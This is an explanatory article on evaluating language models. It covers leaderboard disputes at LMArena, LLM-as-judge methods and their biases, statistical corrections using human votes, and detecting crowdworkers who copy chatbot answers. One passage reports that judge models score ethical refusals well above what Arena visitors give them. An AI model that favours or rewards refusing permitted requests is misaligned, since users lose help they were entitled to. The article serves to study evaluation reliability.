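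Singh and colleagues gave much larger estimates, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. The two estimates can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants should increase the gain. The gain also depends on how much the variants differ, and *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the site, objects that the researchers chose the amount of variation arbitrarily.

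Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the real site. Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap. But a developer can still gain from that noise by picking the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The researchers never saw the scores of Meta's variants, so nobody can tell from their data how much Meta gained.

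*Feedback on Figure 7* also defends choosing among variants that really do differ, because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help find the best model. This would be a good defence if votes measured only quality. But when voters also favour length, cheerfulness and compliance, the variant with the most of these may win. Fresh votes won't correct that advantage, because the new voters are likely to share the same tastes.

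### Who gets the data

Testing also gives developers data about what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, partly because the site showed their models more often. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of comparisons, while no model from the smaller developer Reka took part in more than 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

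The two sides also disputed how much of the data went to open models, which anyone can download. LMArena said the share was 40.9% and accused the researchers of claiming 8.8%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only their weights published. Those add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about which models count as open.

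Singh and colleagues tested whether such data could help a developer by training three versions of a model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. The models' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% respectively. LMArena objected that no people voted in this experiment. A language model judged the answers to ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site. The experiment shows that the data helped with Arena-like requests, but not how far the model would have climbed on the real leaderboard. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Visitors also repeat prompts, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

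The researchers had a stake in the outcome, which they disclosed. Eight of the 13 worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. LMArena said that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, and that any developer could ask for private tests.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that was tested privately keeps a "preliminary" label until it has enough new votes after release, and Arena publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had also asked for a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and for publication of every score. Arena still lets developers test several variants, as capacity allows, and sends them the results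 privately. Willison objected in 2025 that unpublished scores encourage developers to game the system. The preliminary label doesn't solve that problem, because readers still can't see how many other versions the developer tried.

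## Can language models replace the human raters?

Developers can also use a language model as the judge. It reads the same request and two answers that a crowdworker would, then outputs a verdict. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (April 2026) reports that most developers and researchers who use judges either treat the output as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb fixes.

### How a model judge votes

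The usual procedure comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*:

1. The developer writes a prompt with instructions, the user's request and two answers labelled A and B. The instructions tell the judge to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, and to ignore the answers' order and length.
2. The judge writes a short explanation and then a verdict: A, B or a tie.
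3. The developer runs the judge again with the two answers swapped.
4. An answer wins only if the judge picks it both times. If the verdicts conflict, the result is a tie.

The second run is necessary because telling a judge to ignore the order doesn't work. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. An early version of Claude did so 24% of the time, and mostly chose whichever answer came first.

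Wrong answers also misled GPT-4, even on maths problems it could solve by itself. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the researchers had it solve the problem separately and pasted that solution into the prompt, that number fell to three.

The claim that language model judges agree with humans about as often as humans agree with each other also comes from this paper. On MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, while they agreed with one another 81% of the time.

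Those figures leave out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, which removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With these included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, or about 49% and 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. GPT-4 still did as well as a person, but neither rate is very high.

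Agreement also depended on how closely matched the models were, rising from 70% for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot. The top models on Arena's leaderboard are closely matched, so the 70% figure is the better guide to how a judge would do there.

### The case for replacement

Language models judge much faster than people. In August 2026, Jha ran three freely downloadable models on a single workstation. Each judged 2,500 pairs in both orders in 49 to 122 minutes, or roughly one verdict a second. A person who needs seven minutes per pair would take about 290 hours to judge the 2,500 pairs once, at a cost of about $3,500. Even at 40 seconds per pair, the job would take 28 hours.

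A developer can also keep a downloadable judge model and run it on next year's models, but a human panel is harder to reassemble. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess models on executive decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes steadily less feasible as the organisers lose access to the original experts.

Some model judges also track average human opinion better than individual raters do. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores how well chatbots support their users' control over their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or leaving big decisions to the user. The paper compared OpenAI's o3 with 468 crowdworkers, who assessed 900 responses, with about five people per response. o3's agreement with the mean human score was 0.583 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the average crowdworker's agreement with the mean of the others was 0.320.

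This is good evidence that o3 could replace one crowdworker on that task. It doesn't show that o3 was right, because the average rating it agreed with could be wrong. If most raters like answers with invented web links, as Anthropic's crowdworkers often did in 2022, a judge with the same taste will score higher on agreement than a careful rater who clicks the links.

A language model that scores consistently also has an advantage over any individual rater, because one person's scores include lapses that averaging removes from the group's score. Rewording the introduction to o3's scoring rules hardly changed the scores it gave.

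Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth. When they read cases where o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed, they tended to side with o3. Because they had written the scoring rules, their agreement with o3 mostly shows that o3 applied the rules as they intended.

The more recent *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared language models with better-qualified people on tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a speech is about taxes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all PhD students, labelled 100 texts per study, and so did 13 language models working from the same written rules. A group of 165 crowdworkers labelled a smaller selection.

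The students' agreement with each other (alpha) averaged 0.61 on the seven tasks where they agreed most and 0.28 on the other seven. For every model except the oldest, agreement with the students was between 0.47 and 0.64 on the first group of tasks and between 0.29 and 0.44 on the second. Crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did on both groups.

The models and the students also had trouble with the same texts. On the first group of tasks, the models matched the third student 89% of the time when the other two students agreed on a label, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. Rewriting one study's vague rules raised the students' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models improved to nearly the same level.

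These results may not carry over to preference votes. A researcher can write rules for deciding whether a speech is about taxes. But a developer who asks which answer people like better usually wants the raters' own idea of "better", and detailed rules would replace it with the developer's.

Since judges do well on some tasks and badly on others, developers can test a judge before relying on it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a statistical test that uses a modest number of human labels, but it requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws small panels of human labels, replaces one person's label with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panel gets worse. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended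 mainly on the task.

A language model that passes the test can be used as a rater on the panel without lowering the panel's agreement. It could pass because it shares the human raters' biases, so the test is no more reliable than those raters.

### Where judges and people differ

The three language models Jha tested as judges, two versions of Qwen3.6 and Google's Gemma 4, agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts. The comparisons came from the MultiPref dataset, which includes votes from both groups. On pairs where a judge gave the same verdict whichever response came first, the judges matched the crowdworkers' majority more often than the experts', by 6.9 and 5.2 percentage points for the Qwen models and 3.7 for Gemma. With all pairs included, the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly different from zero.

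Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but couldn't confirm it. Whether or not they did, a developer who replaces crowdworkers with one of these models will probably keep some of the crowdworkers' tastes. The model would be a worse substitute for experts, whose time costs the most, than for crowdworkers.

The order of the answers and the format of the verdict mattered more than the choice of human group. Swapping the answers reversed the judges' preference on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs, so position bias is still large three years after MT-Bench. In another test, Jha changed only how one judge had to write its verdict, from a structured record to a single digit. The two versions agreed on 47.2% of 500 pairs. The verdicts that flipped from one answer to the other show bias rather than noise, since 146 went from A to B and only three went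 from B to A.

Language models also prefer ethical refusals more often than Chatbot Arena's visitors do. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the comparisons from the earlier study of refusals. Ethical refusals won 8% of the time with visitors, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama.

The fourfold difference is partly an effect of ties. Visitors called a tie much more often than the judges did, which lowers the win rate of every kind of answer. Counting a tie as half a win gives a fairer comparison:

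| Answer | Visitors | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34% | 28.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |

Ethical refusals still do better with the judges, by 12 and 6 points. Technical refusals do not, so the judges don't simply score all unhelpful answers higher. Pasch attributes this to developers training their models to refuse harmful requests, which leads the models to score the same behaviour highly in others. The study didn't observe any training, so this is a plausible guess. Pasch declines to say whether the visitors or the judges are right. A developer worried that an answer might harm people could reasonably prefer the judges' verdicts, but shouldn't present them as what users want.

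Style also biases language models used as judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that these judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following. The size of the bias varies between judges. In Pasch's data, length biased GPT-4o less than it biased human visitors. An answer one standard deviation longer than average was 10.8 points more likely to win with visitors, 13.5 with Llama and 5.8 with GPT-4o.

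A judge may also favour its own answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 points higher than people did, and Claude 25 points higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models, so the researchers couldn't conclude whether judges are biased towards their own answers. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) treat this bias as established, citing work from 2023 and 2024. That evidence concerns older models, but a developer can lower the risk by not using a model to judge itself.

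A judge can also rank models exactly backwards when they are better than it is, as Dorner and colleagues prove. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and its answers serve as the answer key. Model X gets those 80 and five others right, and model Y gets those 80 and 15 others right, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The key is wrong on the other 20 questions, so correct answers there count as mistakes and wrong answers count as correct. X therefore scores 95 and Y scores 85.

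Real models' mistakes don't follow such a regular pattern. When researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, to mark the top ten models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the order came out badly scrambled but not reversed. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can still be wrong about a model's win rate by as much as 15 points in either direction, so a high agreement rate doesn't rule out a scrambled ranking.

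### Correcting a judge with human votes

A developer can combine human raters with a language model judge, and use a few human votes to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. This method, prediction-powered inference, combines a small set of human labels with a larger set from an automatic rater that may be biased (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024, *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*).

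Say the judge gives model A a 60% win rate on 10,000 pairs. People vote on another 500 pairs, which the judge also rates. On these shared pairs, A wins 61% with the judge and 55% with people. The judge is therefore about six points too generous to A:

corrected win rate = 60% + (55% − 61%) = 54%

This removes the judge's bias, but it can add noise. On each shared pair, the human vote minus the judge's vote is 0 if they agree, and 1 or −1 if they don't. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, this difference has a variance of 0.30 − 0.06², or about 0.296, while the human votes have a variance of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.248. The correction is therefore noisier than the human votes, and the developer would have done better to ignore the judge. With these numbers, the plain correction helps only if disagreement is below about 24%.

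The solution is to use the judge's verdicts less heavily. The same calculation can start from the human result:

corrected win rate = 55% + w × (60% − 61%)

Setting the weight w to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on r, the correlation between the judge's votes and people's. In this example r is 0.39 and the best weight is about 0.38, which gives 54.6%.

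| Method | Win rate | 95% margin of error | Worth in human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 pairs | 60% | ±1.0, ignoring bias | – |
| People alone, 500 pairs | 55% | ±4.4 | 500 |
| Plain correction | 54% | ±4.9 | about 400 |
| Weighted correction | 54.6% | ±4.0 | about 585 |

The judge alone has by far the smallest margin of error and is probably the furthest from the truth.

Running the judge on more pairs would barely help. Dorner and colleagues show that even unlimited verdicts multiply the worth of the human votes by at most

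1 / (1 − r²)

In the example, the limit is a factor of 1.18, so the 500 votes are worth at most about 590. The researchers also prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same votes and verdicts. When both win rates are close to 50%, r is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. Agreement of 85%, the MT-Bench figure without ties, gives an r of 0.7 and almost doubles the value of the votes. Multiplying their value by five would take agreement of about 95%.

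Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels when it evaluates a new model that is better than the judge. This limit applies to scores such as right or wrong, when the judge marks answers correctly no more often than the model gets them right. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes in 100 answers and the judge makes 15 marking errors. At best, the judge catches all ten mistakes but also rejects 15 good answers, so somebody still has to find out which of the 25 rejections are deserved. The judge then multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1.5.

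A win rate near 50% doesn't meet that condition if the judge agrees with people more often than the model wins, so a very good judge of preferences could push the multiplier above two. In the researchers' tests with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, the multiplier came close to two for some models but stayed below it for all six. The earlier studies they review rarely found a gain of more than 50%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the human votes cost. The 85 extra votes in the example would save about $120 if human votes cost $1.40 each, but nearly $1,400 at the lawyers' rate of $16.

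Developers can also use the judge to decide which pairs people should see. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more human ratings on the kinds of items where the judge predicts them poorly, and gives a way to calculate how many a study needs. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting more simply, by using the judge's scores to organise an ordinary human sample, and adding further corrections only if they are shown to improve the result enough to justify their full cost. This is probably the better advice for a small team, because elaborate corrections bring modest gains and a badly weighted one can make the estimate worse.

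### Raters who ask a chatbot

All these corrections depend on the human votes coming from humans. A crowdworker who is paid per task can save time by pasting both answers into a chatbot and submitting its choice. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models on a summarising task. That estimate is a poor guide to preference votes in 2026. Chatbots have improved since 2023, which makes cheating more tempting, but voting takes less work than summarising, so cheating saves less time.

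The figure can still be used to estimate the possible damage. Suppose 40% of the votes on the 500 shared pairs were copied from the same judge the developer is trying to correct. The human win rate would rise from 55% to 57.4%, and the plain correction would give 56.4% instead of 54%. Disagreement between the judge and the supposed humans would fall from 30% to 18%, which would narrow the margin of error from ±4.9 to ±3.8 and make the less accurate result look more reliable.

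To catch workers who copy a language model's votes, Zhang and colleagues look for information in the votes that a model couldn't have supplied. Software that detects machine-written text can't help, because a vote for A or B has no writing style. The developer first runs a model on the same pairs and groups them by its verdict. Among the pairs where the model chose A, an honest worker will sometimes choose B, and will tend to do so on the same pairs as other honest workers. A worker who copies the model will choose A every time, so their votes will match other workers' votes no more often on the same pair than on two different pairs. The method scores each worker by the difference between these two rates of agreement, which is about zero for copiers.

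In tests on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheats, this method was the most robust of those compared. It can catch workers who copy a model or answer at random, even if they do so only some of the time. It is much less reliable against people who form their own view and then mix it with the model's answer. It works best when the developer's model resembles the one the cheats use.

An honest rater with unusual tastes could also get a low score, since workers score higher when they agree with others. Dropping all low scorers might therefore remove real differences of opinion along with the cheating. The method also needs several people to vote on the same pairs, so it can't be used on Arena's ordinary votes.

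Developers can try to prevent copying instead. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copy and paste in their crowdworker study and added several checks for bots. This slows cheating, but a worker can still photograph the screen and show the picture to a chatbot.
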